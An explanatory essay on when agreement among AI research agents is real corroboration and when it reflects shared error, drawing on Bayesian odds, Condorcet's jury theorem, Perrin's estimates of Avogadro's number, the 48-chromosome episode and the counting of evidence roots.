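# Agreement among independent AI investigations: corroboration or shared error?

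## What agreement between investigators can and cannot show

Scientists trust a result more when several groups have reached it separately. Similarly, one kitchen scale may be off by fifty grams, but five scales from different shops are unlikely to share that error. Developers of AI systems now apply this reasoning to machines. *Autonomous Agents Coordinating Distributed Discovery Through Emergent Artifact Exchange* (Wang, Marom and colleagues, 2026) likens science to "crowd-sourced reasoning", in which independent investigations "gradually converge on robust explanations", and describes a network of AI agents built to work in that way. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a similar system, Station, in which agents propose and pursue their own research directions without a central planner.

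Whether the comparison holds depends on what the investigators share, and AI agents can share almost everything. Ten agents may be copies of the same network, using the same program to query the same database. If all ten reach the same conclusion, it may be true, or it may be what that network, program and database would produce whether or not it was true.

In this report, an agent is an AI model that plans and carries out many steps of work with tools such as code, databases and simulations. Its base model is the trained network it runs on. Thousands of agents can run on one base model at the same time, and giving them different names or scientific specialties does not change the network. Convergence means that separate investigations reach the same result, for whatever reason. Corroboration is convergence that raises the probability that the result is true. A shared error is a mistake that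 several investigators make for the same reason, and it produces convergence as readily as the truth does.

Conditional independence separates corroboration from convergence. Two investigators' reports are conditionally independent if, given the truth, knowing one provides no further information about the other. Reports from good investigators will still be correlated overall, because both tend to report what is true. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives the example of three analysts who predict that a firm will default. One has read the audited accounts, another has payment data from the firm's banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. If the accounts are misleading, that is no reason to doubt the interviews. But if three analysts write different, detailed arguments that all rely on the same credit-rating report, and the rating is wrong, all three are probably wrong.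 An outsider who sees only the predictions cannot tell the two groups apart.

### How agreement changes the odds

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on this. Suppose that each investigator reports a hypothesis H with probability *a* when H is true and with probability *b* when H is false. The odds of H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. One report of H multiplies these odds by *a*/*b*, the likelihood ratio. If *n* conditionally independent investigators all report H, the chance of that happening is *a*ⁿ when H is true and *b*ⁿ when it is false, so

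odds after = odds before × (*a*/*b*)ⁿ.

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, one report multiplies the odds by 9 and three reports multiply them by 729. Agreement looks so powerful because three such reports raise the probability of a hypothesis from 1% to about 88%.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so *a* need not be high. If an investigator finds a real effect only 30% of the time but reports a false one only 1% of the time, a positive report multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 30. If *a* equals *b*, the ratio is 1 and agreement leaves the odds unchanged for any *n*. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* notes that reports from sources that answer at random do not change our confidence.

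The ratio also grows as the claim gets more specific. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, considers two independent eyewitnesses who tell the same unusual story. Either story alone might look fabricated, but together they are much stronger because two liars working separately would be unlikely to invent the same odd details. Likewise, agreement on a figure to three digits should count for more than agreement on a yes or a no, since a figure can be wrong in many more ways.

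That argument holds only if wrong answers are spread across the many possible errors, and language models often make the same error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Investigators are seldom unanimous, but the French mathematician Condorcet published a result about majorities in 1785. If the members of a group are independent and each is right with the same probability, greater than one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. Three such investigators who are each right 70% of the time have a correct majority 78% of the time, and eleven have one about 92% of the time. Antoine Augustin Cournot drew a similar conclusion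 about unanimous witnesses in the nineteenth century. If each witness is right more often than not and the causes of their errors are completely independent, the probability that their testimony is true generally approaches one as their number grows (*Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities*, English translation 2019).

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions. There are exactly two alternatives, and one is correct. Everyone votes for exactly one, and the majority decides. All voters are equally competent and more likely to be right than wrong, and no vote depends on another vote or on any outside factor.

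The last condition, independence, is the hardest to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to assume that investigators who never communicate must be independent. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the voters may still have heard the same witness, learned the same method or sat in the same overheated room. Any such common cause makes their errors correlated.

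One repair is to treat the common causes as fixed and ask whether the votes are independent given those causes. Often they are. But some of those causes are misleading, such as a witness who lies convincingly. Most voters are then more likely to be wrong than right, and adding voters makes a correct majority less likely. The encyclopedia describes a version of the theorem, due to Dietrich and Spiekermann, that allows for this. As the group grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the shared evidence favors the right answer, plus half the chance that it favors neither answer. If the evidence misleads in one case out of ten and favors the right answer in the other nine, a jury of a million is right 90% of the time.

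Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive a similar limit for judgments that a common factor pushes up and down together. If each agent is right with probability *p*, and the common factor gives their underlying judgments a correlation ρ, the error of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For agents that are right 80% of the time, with ρ = 0.5, the error falls from 20% to about 12% and no number of further agents will lower it.

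### A trap that catches everyone

An all-or-nothing version of the same problem fits in one line of algebra. Suppose that with probability *c* there is a trap: something in the common set-up makes every investigator report H, whether or not H is true. With probability 1 − *c* there is no trap and the investigators are conditionally independent, as before. All *n* then report H with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*ⁿ when H is true and *c* + (1 − *c*)*b*ⁿ when it is false, and their agreement multiplies the odds by

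[*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*ⁿ] / [*c* + (1 − *c*)*b*ⁿ].

The table gives the result for *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1 and a trap in one case out of a hundred.

| Agreeing reports | Factor without a trap | Factor with *c* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 81 | 41 |
| 3 | 729 | 67 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 65 |
| 10 | about 3.5 billion | 36 |
| 50 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.5 |

A 1% risk of a trap hardly matters for a single report. By the third agreeing report it has removed nine tenths of the factor, and from the fourth onward each extra agreeing report lowers confidence in H. The early losses come from the denominator. Three untrapped investigators all report a false H only once in a thousand times, so when all three do report one, the trap is nearly always the reason. The later fall comes from the numerator. An untrapped investigator misses a true H one time in ten, so ten of them all find it only 35% of the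 time. As the number of investigators grows, unanimity without a trap becomes unlikely even if H is true, while the trap produces it every time. If H was as likely as not to begin with, a trap accounts for about 80% of the cases in which fifty investigators all report H.

The factor falls because investigators sometimes miss the truth. If *a* were 1, it would climb to 100 and stay there. Whatever the value of *a*, unanimity can never multiply the odds by more than 1/*c*, because the numerator cannot exceed 1 and the denominator cannot drop below *c*. Someone who puts the chance of a trap at one in a hundred therefore knows that agreement multiplies the odds by at most 100, even without knowing how good the investigators are.

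A dissenting report can therefore strengthen the case for H. If each trapped investigator still has a 5% chance of reporting against H, ten out of ten reports for H multiply its odds by about 59, while nine out of ten multiply them by about 123. The second figure is higher because the one dissenting report is some evidence that there was no trap.

This reasoning follows *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016), which studies systems with a rare hidden failure. Its first example is an imaginary Roman pot, made in either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so the laboratory repeats it. But workshops in both countries added the element to 1% of pots, and those pots test positive 90% of the time. If every result is positive, confidence that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five tests, then falls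 back toward 50% with further tests.

Gunn and colleagues then turn to police line-ups, using error rates from experiments in which eyewitnesses missed a guilty suspect 48% of the time and picked an innocent one about 13% of the time. If one line-up in a hundred is biased, so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt, confidence in guilt starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. They find the same intuition in the Talmud, under which the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, had to acquit a defendant in a capital case if its judges unanimously found him guilty.

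A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, called the conclusions mostly reasonable "if a bit exaggerated". The blogger could not believe that a growing crowd of unanimous witnesses ends up no better than a random guess, and suspected that an independence assumption was responsible. That suspicion is fair for the extreme result, because confidence returns to even odds only if a biased line-up carries no information about guilt. Gunn and colleagues themselves show, in the pot example, that if the spoiled test keeps a little of its power, confidence dips and then climbs toward certainty as results accumulate. The decline also comes early largely because the witnesses miss half of the guilty. For agents that rarely miss, it would come later or be too slight to notice, and the main concern is the ceiling of 1/*c*.

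The trap may also be more common when H is false. If its probability is *c*₁ when H is true and *c*₀ when H is false, the factor tends to *c*₁/*c*₀ as *n* grows. If H is an attractive misconception, *c*₀ can exceed *c*₁, and the agreement of a very large group is then evidence against H. Li and Hai reach a milder conclusion about committees of AI agents, that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality when the agents' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

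Measurements on language models show how far unanimity can fall short. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, which is odds of ten to one. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time, or roughly ten thousand to one. The figures flatter the theory of shared error somewhat. "Right" meant agreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which the humans were divided, where the models may have had a defensible reading of their own. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Still, a gap of that size would not disappear with a few relabeled sentences. (The title's "two effective votes" refers to the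 effective number of reports, meaning how many fully independent reports would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand.)

An honest, independent panel should show quite a lot of disagreement, according to Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers take each side in 61% of cases. A panel that hardly ever splits is therefore suspicious, although the questions may simply be easy. People do not seem to make this inference unaided. In the experiments of *Too Good to Be True – Individual and Collective Decision-Making with Misleading Signals*, where too much evidence on one side could be a sign of deception, participants did poorly, and groups did about as badly as individuals.

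### Where investigators can share an error

The probability *c* covers anything that could lead every investigator to the same wrong result. For AI agents, this can happen at at least six layers: the data, the tools, the literature, the base model, the instructions, and access to one another's results.

Shared data are the most familiar source of shared error. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that ten papers on the same dataset are not ten independent confirmations. If the thermometer used to collect the data was miscalibrated, every competent analysis will reproduce the error, and better analysts will agree more closely on the wrong result.

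Laboratories with identical software and equipment can share systematic errors even when each collects its own data. Gunn and colleagues give an extreme example from cryptography. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a composite number at most one time in four, so 64 repetitions should reduce the risk to 2⁻¹²⁸. But the repetitions all run on one computer, and a cosmic ray can flip a bit in the program so that it accepts every number. The chance of that in a month is only about 2.6 in ten trillion, but this is still more than 2⁸⁰ times the risk calculated from the mathematics alone.

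An agent can look up published papers, and its base model has already learned from many of them. A mistake that the field has repeated for years therefore reaches the agent through both its searches and its training. Journals' bias toward positive findings affects both too, leaving out failed attempts that might have made the agent more cautious.

A shared base model can also lead investigators to the same errors. Li and Hai put the same questions to 28 language models and also sampled each model repeatedly, with some randomness in its answers. The underlying errors of repeated samples from one model were highly correlated, with a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that as the number of such samples grows, a vote among them settles on the answer the model gives most often, so the vote's accuracy approaches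 the share of questions on which that answer is correct. On the remaining questions, more samples only make the wrong answer look better supported. These findings concern single answers. An agent makes many more choices in a long investigation, which might cause copies of a model to diverge more, or might give a shared tendency more chances to affect their results.

A prompt that names the favored hypothesis, or asks only for supporting evidence, can bias every agent that receives it, just as an officer who nods toward the suspect in a line-up biases every witness. Changing the base model would not remove this bias, because it comes from the prompt.

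Finally, agents may see one another's results, often by design. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) presents EinsteinArena, a platform on which agents read and build on earlier solutions to open scientific problems. Sharing helps agents find better solutions, but it undermines agreement as evidence, because an agent that repeats a conclusion it has read may have added nothing. This matters little for EinsteinArena, which takes problems whose solutions a program can check exactly or nearly so. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes a similar rule on the research platform ClawdLab, where claims are judged by the output of an external tool rather than by how many agents endorse them. Such direct checks remove the need to judge how strong agreement is as evidence. That need arises for claims about materials, markets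 or cells, where the decisive test is slow or expensive and agreement has to stand in for it.

The risks from each layer add up. If each of the six layers carried an independent 1% chance of a trap leading to H, the chance of at least one trap would be nearly 6%, and unanimity could multiply the odds of H by no more than about 17. Fixing one layer leaves the risks from the others. For example, agents built on six different base models but querying the same flawed database would still share its flaw.

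### Agreeing on an answer and agreeing on an explanation

Investigators can agree that something is so and disagree about why. A well-known dataset on Atlantic hurricanes shows an association between the femininity of a storm's name and the number of people it killed. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) uses this dataset to compare two AI discovery systems because the association has several possible explanations. People may take a storm with a woman's name less seriously. The name may also partly reflect when the storm occurred, since Atlantic hurricanes were given only women's names for a quarter of a century before 1979. The severity of the storms matters too, as do a few exceptionally deadly ones. A hundred agents could compute the association and all get the right number without giving any reason to prefer one of these explanations. Their agreement is evidence about H only if H is the claim that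 distinguishes these explanations.

A group can also agree by majority on every step of an argument and still reject the conclusion. Suppose five investigators review an explanation with three steps, and a different investigator doubts each step. Each step has the support of four investigators, but only two accept the whole explanation. Counting votes step by step would make it look as if the group accepted the explanation, when most of its members do not.

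Independent agreement on an explanation should be stronger evidence than agreement on an answer alone, because an explanation is more specific, but this may not hold for AI agents. Language models learned to produce fluent explanations from their training texts, and models with similar training may offer the same textbook mechanism for a pattern whatever actually produced it. An explanation is robust if it survives changes to the methods, data or assumptions that could have produced it falsely, and counting the agents who offer it does not test this.

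## Perrin's count of molecules: the standard example from human science

Philosophers of science usually cite the French physicist Jean Perrin's count of molecules as an example of a result that survived such changes. In the early 1900s some chemists and physicists still thought that matter might be continuous, and that atoms were at best a handy way of writing down chemical proportions. In *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin compared thirteen estimates of Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a gram-molecule of a substance (2 grams of hydrogen, for instance, or 32 grams of oxygen). Some of the estimates were his own and others came from other laboratories. They drew on phenomena as different as the jittering of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky, the light from a furnace and the decay of radium. All of them fell between 60 × 10²² and 75 × 10²². The modern value is 60.2 × 10²².

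### Weighing a molecule with grains of resin

Perrin's best-known method starts from the atmosphere. Gravity pulls air molecules down while their own motion scatters them, so the density of air halves with every 6 kilometers of height. Lighter molecules spread higher. Hydrogen molecules have a sixteenth of the mass of oxygen molecules, so it takes sixteen times the height for hydrogen's density to halve.

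Perrin supposed that visible grains in water would behave like very large molecules, with the same average energy of motion. If so, they too should thin out with height, but over a much shorter distance. He made the grains from gamboge, a yellow resin, and sorted them by size in a centrifuge. After several months, a kilogram of gamboge gave him a few tenths of a gram of nearly equal grains. He measured their density and radius in three ways each, because he trusted no single measurement of anything so small. Then he counted them under a microscope at different heights, looking through a pinhole that showed only a few at a time. In one series of 13,000 grains, the numbers at four equally spaced heights were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. If the number fell by the same fraction at each step, the proportions would be 100, 48, 23 and 11.1.

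If there are *n*₀ grains at one level and *n* at a height *H* above it, the theory requires

ln(*n*₀/*n*) = N*V*(*D* − *d*)*gH* / *RT*,

where *V* is the volume of a grain, *D* and *d* are the densities of the grain and the liquid, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. Perrin could measure everything except N. The idea is simple enough without the formula. If the grains thin out by half in 6 micrometers and air does so in 6 kilometers, a grain weighs a billion times as much in water as an air molecule does, so anyone who can weigh the grain can weigh the molecule.

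Perrin's most careful series gave 68 × 10²² for N. He and his collaborators also varied the volume of the grains fiftyfold, changed the resin, cooled the water to −9 °C and heated it to 60 °C, and replaced the water with a glycerine mixture 125 times as viscous. In glycerine the grains were lighter than the liquid and collected at the top. N stayed between 65 and 72 × 10²² throughout. Nobody could have known this in advance, because the formula would have given an infinite N if all the grains had sunk to the bottom, and zero if they had stayed evenly spread.

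### Counting helium atoms

Another of the thirteen methods uses no grains and no liquid. Radium emits alpha particles, which become helium atoms. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted the particles one by one, by letting each set off a small electrical discharge that jerked the needle of an electrometer. They concluded that a gram of radium emits 3.4 × 10¹⁰ particles a second, or 1.072 × 10¹⁸ a year. James Dewar, and later Bertram Boltwood and Rutherford, collected the helium. A gram of radium, together with its decay products, yielded 156 cubic millimeters a year, and the radium alone accounted for a quarter of that, or 0.039 cubic centimeters. A gram-molecule of any gas fills about 22,400 cubic centimeters, and a molecule of helium is a single atom, so

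N = 1.072 × 10¹⁸ × 22,400 / 0.039 ≈ 62 × 10²².

Marie Curie and André Debierne did the same with polonium and got 65 × 10²². Perrin entered 64 in his table. Most of that table appears here, and the question mark in it is his.

| Phenomenon | N, in units of 10²² |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| Grains: distribution with height | 68.3 |
| Grains: displacement over time | 68.8 |
| Grains: rotation | 65 |
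| Grains: diffusion | 69 |
| Cloudiness of fluids near their critical point | 75 |
| Blue of the sky | 60 (?) |
| Spectrum of black-body radiation | 64 |
| Helium produced by radioactive decay | 64 |
| Radium lost by decay | 71 |
| Energy radiated by radium | 60 |

The mean of all thirteen values is 66, nearly a tenth too high, and none of them falls clearly below the modern figure. The four values from grains agree better with one another than with the modern figure. They shared at least one possible source of error, the measured radius of the grains. A radius measured 3% too small raises N by about 9% in the height method, where N varies as one over the cube of the radius, and by 3% in the displacement method. Whether or not this was the cause, the table is much better evidence that molecules exist, and roughly how many there are, than for the second digit of N.

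### Why the agreement persuaded people

Estimates of N from the viscosity of gases were decades old by then, but they could be off by 30% and depended on several assumptions about how molecules collide. Perrin thought these estimates were not fully convincing, and that reaching the same values by entirely independent routes would be much more so. Patterson (2010) writes in *Les Atomes: a landmark book in chemistry* that after Perrin's book appeared, almost all chemists and physicists accepted atoms and molecules as real objects of about the size accepted today. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, had already conceded in 1909.

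The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that the agreement is convincing because it points to a common cause. If there were no molecules, experiments on gases, grains and radium would have nothing to do with one another, and their agreement on N would be an "utterly astonishing coincidence" (quoted in Mayo 1996, *The Experimental Basis from Which to Test Hypotheses*). If there are molecules, all of the experiments count the same things. Nancy Cartwright, whom Mayo also quotes, argued that each result might be an artifact of its apparatus, but it would be odd for so many artifacts to match.

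William Wimsatt's account of robustness puts this in terms of probability. Each further method makes it less likely that all of them are misleading at once, because their chances of error multiply, as they do for independent investigators.

That works only if the failures are independent, and in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that in good scientific practice they often are not. His example is Brownian motion, the jittering of small grains in a fluid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw it in the pollen of one plant, then in the pollen of other plants, and then in powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx. These experiments had nearly everything in common, including the water and the way the particles were suspended in it, so anyone who learned that one was misleading would have doubted the others too. But the pollen from other plants still ruled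 out the peculiar shape of the first pollen as the cause, and the minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter.

On Schupbach's account, a new method has to separate the favored hypothesis H from some rival that also explains the results so far, but it need not differ from the old methods in every way. Getting the same result again should be nearly certain if H is true and very unlikely if the rival is true. If the result is the same, it eliminates the rival and makes H more probable. Suppose that after the earlier results H has a probability of 50%, the rival has 30%, and all other, unnamed explanations together have 20%. If the new result eliminates the rival and is fully predicted by every remaining explanation, H rises to 50/70, or about 71%. The unnamed explanations also rise, from 20% to about 29%, so eliminating one rival does nothing against an error that nobody has thought of.

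Schupbach mentions the thirteen values of N only in passing, but his test applies to them easily.

| Rival explanation of the agreement so far | Method that tests it | What the rival predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Something peculiar to gamboge sets the spacing of the grains | Grains of mastic, another resin | A different N for mastic |
| A grain has twice the energy of a molecule | Helium from radium, which involves no grains | A radium value twice the grain value |
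| The electrometer misses half of the alpha particles | Grains in water, which involve no electrometer | A radium value half the grain value |

None of these predictions came true. The second row also shows that thirteen overstates the number of independent methods. All four grain methods assume that a grain and a molecule have the same average energy. If the grains had twice as much, all four would give half the true N and still agree with one another. They therefore count as one method for ruling out that possibility, and only an estimate from outside the group could expose the mistake.

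Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account has limits when the "methods" are theoretical models rather than experiments.

### What did Perrin achieve?

Mayo thinks that philosophers have overstated the importance of the thirteen-way agreement. In her view, Perrin's conclusions about Brownian motion did not depend on it. Before he began, experimenters had spent decades ruling out other causes. They had tested the motion in light and dark, in town and country, and under heat, cold, magnetism and electricity, and had kept slides for up to twenty years to see whether it would stop. Perrin then dealt with the possible artifacts in his own experiments without using the estimates based on the blue of the sky or on radium. Mayo argues that he had to, because otherwise he would have had no reliable value of N to compare with the others.

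The dates support her, since Ostwald changed his mind four years before the full table appeared. Still, careful work with grains could not have checked the assumption that grains have the same energy as molecules. Perrin needed an outside comparison for that, and even in his early work he compared his result with the value from the viscosity of gases. Both the careful checking and the outside comparison seem to have been necessary. Thirteen methods would have made a much weaker case if none had been checked, and four well-checked methods would have left the assumption about energy without independent support.

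In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, Bas van Fraassen (2008) argues that the real significance of Perrin's work was that it completed the "empirical grounding" of the kinetic theory, which explains heat and pressure by the motion of molecules, not that it proved atoms exist. A theory is grounded if measurements can fix the value of every quantity that matters in it, and if different ways of fixing a value agree. The theory had previously failed to meet the second condition. In the 1820s the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulfur vapor and got results that seemed impossible to reconcile with Avogadro's hypothesis that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules, and by 1836 he wanted to remove the word "atom" from chemistry.

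Van Fraassen's reading also shows how much the methods relied on prior assumptions. Watching grains settle counts as a measurement of N only for someone who already accepts that molecules push the grains about. Perrin also mostly modeled molecules as hard elastic balls, which physicists already had reason to think was wrong. But the shared theory did not guarantee the agreement, and van Fraassen, following Clark Glymour, explains why with the gas law *PV* = *RT*. Suppose that *R* is unknown. A pressure of 2, a volume of 3 and a temperature of 30 give *R* = 0.2. A second measurement, with a pressure of 3 and a volume of 1, gives 0.2 again if the temperature is 15. If the temperature had been 11, *R* would have been 0.27, which would have counted against the law. Both calculations assume the law, yet their results could still have conflicted with it. In the same way, Perrin's grains and Rutherford's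 radium could have given values of N a thousand times apart.

Perrin noticed that N could be eliminated, which reduces thirteen equations that share one unknown to twelve that contain only observable quantities. One of the twelve predicts how fast tiny spheres diffuse in water from the brightness of the yellow light in a furnace of molten iron. Van Fraassen takes this as a sign of how empirical the project was. A realist will reply that the twelve equations are what needs explaining, and that nobody would have thought of connecting furnaces with diffusion without molecules. Perrin similarly said that dropping the molecules would be like cutting the roots of a plant because it was growing well.

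Van Fraassen's reading also leaves open a narrower question about what is left of Perrin's argument without the assumption that grains have the energy of molecules. *Implications for Molecular-Kinetic Theory* (2020) addresses this question and distinguishes two easily confused claims. The first is that Perrin's results successfully tested whether molecular motion causes Brownian motion, and the second is that they grounded the theory by supplying its basic values.

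### Can varied evidence be worse?

The lesson most people draw from Perrin is the variety-of-evidence thesis. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens 2001) states it as the claim that positive results from several independent instruments confirm a hypothesis more than positive results from one. Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* presents a model in which this seemingly obvious thesis sometimes fails.

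In a simplified version, an instrument has a 0.2 probability of being reliable, in which case it always reports the truth. Otherwise it answers at random and reports H 20% of the time. Suppose the same instrument reports H twice. If H is false, the instrument must be unreliable and have reported H twice by chance, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. If H is true, the probability of two such reports is 0.2 + 0.032 = 0.232. The two reports therefore multiply the odds of H by about 7.3. With two separate instruments, the probabilities are 0.16² = 0.0256 if H is false and 0.36² = 0.1296 if H is true, so the factor is only about 5.1. Two reports from the same instrument are stronger evidence here because an instrument that answers at random would rarely report H twice, so the second report is evidence that the instrument is reliable.

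The result depends on how an unreliable instrument behaves. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced random answers with a systematic bias and found that the thesis held again. Suppose that an unreliable instrument in the example always gives the same answer, with a 20% chance that this answer is H. Repeating the measurement then adds nothing, so two reports from one instrument multiply the odds by only 0.36/0.16, or 2.25, while one report from each of two instruments still multiplies them by 5.1. This case is more relevant because most of the shared errors in the previous section, such as a miscalibrated thermometer or a misconception in the literature, resemble a stuck instrument much more than a random one.

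Claveau also considered sources that are partly independent, and found that a gradual increase in independence can sometimes weaken confirmation. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replied that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent in two ways. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) questions the assumption in both earlier models that an unreliable instrument provides no information. In its model, reliable instruments make random errors, and biased ones do not always give the same report. *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses* starts from Paul Horwich's idea that varied evidence is valuable because it eliminates rival hypotheses, which is close to Schupbach's view. Horwich's approach vindicates the thesis, but only in a fairly narrow domain.

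None of this undermines Perrin's result, since the methods he relied on did not give random results and he had tested his own at length. But it does mean that using varied methods is not better in itself, because a second instrument of unknown quality can provide less evidence than another reading from the first.

### Forty-eight chromosomes

Human scientists have also agreed on things that were false. From the 1920s until 1956, biologists generally accepted that human cells have 48 chromosomes, although they have 46.

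The figure came mainly from Theophilus Painter, a zoologist at the University of Texas. In 1921 he reported seeing only 46 chromosomes in his clearest cells, but by 1923 he had settled on 48. Others then counted 48 too. They shared a technique that made errors likely and an expectation that steered them toward the same number. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks by the standards of the previous section, since 48 is a specific number and there are many ways to miscount.

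Painter and most of those who followed him preserved a piece of tissue, usually from a testis, embedded it in wax and cut it into very thin slices. The chromosomes crowded together and overlapped, and the blade cut through some of them. The counter had to decide whether a bent shape was one chromosome or two, and whether a fragment belonged to a chromosome already counted. Someone who expected 48 could usually find that many, or could suppose that two were hidden if the count came to 46.

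The wrong number persisted for a time after preparations improved. In the early 1950s T. C. Hsu, also in Texas, discovered that cells swell in a dilute salt solution and their chromosomes spread apart, making them far easier to count. He used the method on human cells and still reported 48. At Lund in Sweden, Eva Hansen-Melander, Yngve Melander and Stig Kullander kept finding 46 in liver cells from human embryos, and they gave up the study because they could not find the other two.

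Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, also at Lund, contradicted the accepted count of 48. They grew lung cells from four embryos in culture, which gave them whole cells instead of slices. They added colchicine, a drug that stops cells in the middle of dividing, when the chromosomes are compact, then swelled the cells in dilute solution and squashed them flat. They counted 46 chromosomes almost every time and, unlike the liver group, published the number, in 1956. That year Charles Ford and John Hamerton, in England, found 23 pairs in dividing cells from the testis, the tissue in which Painter had counted 48.

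Under Schupbach's test, the earlier confirmations would have carried little weight. The rival explanation was that the chromosomes were too crowded to count with certainty, and researchers saw the 48 they expected. If that were true, the next person to slice a testis would also count 48, so each new count of that kind did almost nothing to show whether 48 was correct. The Lund group's count of 46 in liver cells could have done so, but it had not been published, and the agreement on 48 looked more complete in the journals than it was.

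## Thirty-two reports from one document: counting evidence instead of agents

The biologists who agreed on 48 chromosomes prepared their own slides. AI agents can be much less independent, because it is easy to give one document to 32 agents and collect 32 reports. Bara measured how the errors in such reports are related, using a small language model that read memos about invented companies. By those measurements, 32 reports on one memo gave about as much evidence as 1.2 independent reports.

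### Evidence roots

An evidence root is an original observation, dataset or document from which one or more reports derive. The three analysts who all relied on one credit rating shared one root, while the three who used accounts, bank payments and interviews had three.

Independent sources are easy to miscount even when the records are public. A clinical trial often leads to several papers with different titles, and a reader who counts papers will take them for separate confirmations. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether language models make this mistake. One case was STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. They showed GPT-5.5 evidence from the main STRIVE paper and asked which of two other papers came from an independent trial, a later analysis of STRIVE or a paper from a separate trial, ARISE. The model chose ARISE ten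 times out of ten. In separate calls, they added only the later STRIVE analysis and asked for a combined judgment, and the model marked it as independent corroboration five times out of five. The same happened with trials of an asthma drug and a kidney treatment. In two later cases, an instruction to group the papers by trial removed the error. Five cases are too few to show how common the mistake is, but a model that can tell when two papers come from the same trial may evidently still count them as independent evidence.

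Reports that descend from one root cannot together contain more information about the truth than the root does, however many there are. Bara derives this from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Summaries, translations and critiques can bring out what is in a document, but they cannot add observations that nobody made. The one exception arises because an agent's base model has learned from other documents. An agent asked only to summarize a report may correct it from memory, and its training then acts as a second root. Bara used invented companies to rule this out.

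Bara calls a report that adds no information to earlier ones an "epistemic Sybil", after the Sybil attack in computer security, in which one participant poses as many. In symbols, a new report *Z* is an epistemic Sybil if I(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0, where Θ is the truth, *R* is the set of earlier reports, and I is the average amount of information that *Z* gives about Θ to someone who already has *R*. The definition doesn't depend on wording, so a long and original argument can be a Sybil, while a report identical to an earlier one may still add information.

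### Why the reports alone cannot settle it

Suppose that a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, and two reports, each with an accuracy of 0.7, both answer yes. If the second is a copy of the first, it adds nothing and the probability of yes is 0.70. If the two are conditionally independent, the probability is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.845.

Bara's theorem is that no rule based only on the reports can be right in both situations. The rule receives the same input in both, two yeses and the accuracy of each, so it must return the same probability, but the correct probability is 0.70 in one and 0.845 in the other. The best compromise is the midpoint, about 0.772, which is off by about 0.072 either way. Choosing the answer at random does not help, because the average error is still at least 0.072 in one of the two situations.

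The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a good estimate is still possible for someone who knows that half of all second reports are copies. Copies always agree, and independent reports of this accuracy agree 58% of the time, so agreement raises the chance of a copy from 50% to 63%. The probability that the answer is yes is then about 0.753. Over many such pairs that figure is correct on average, though it is too high for every copied pair and too low for every independent one. But the estimate depends on knowing the share of copies, which can't be learned from the two yeses alone.

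### A jury that hears one case

Dietrich and List (2004) described a set-up like Bara's earlier, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. They argue that Condorcet's theorem suits jurors who each view the crime scene from a different place and bring back a separate piece of evidence. Real jurors all hear the same evidence in one courtroom, so if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the hair misleads all of them.

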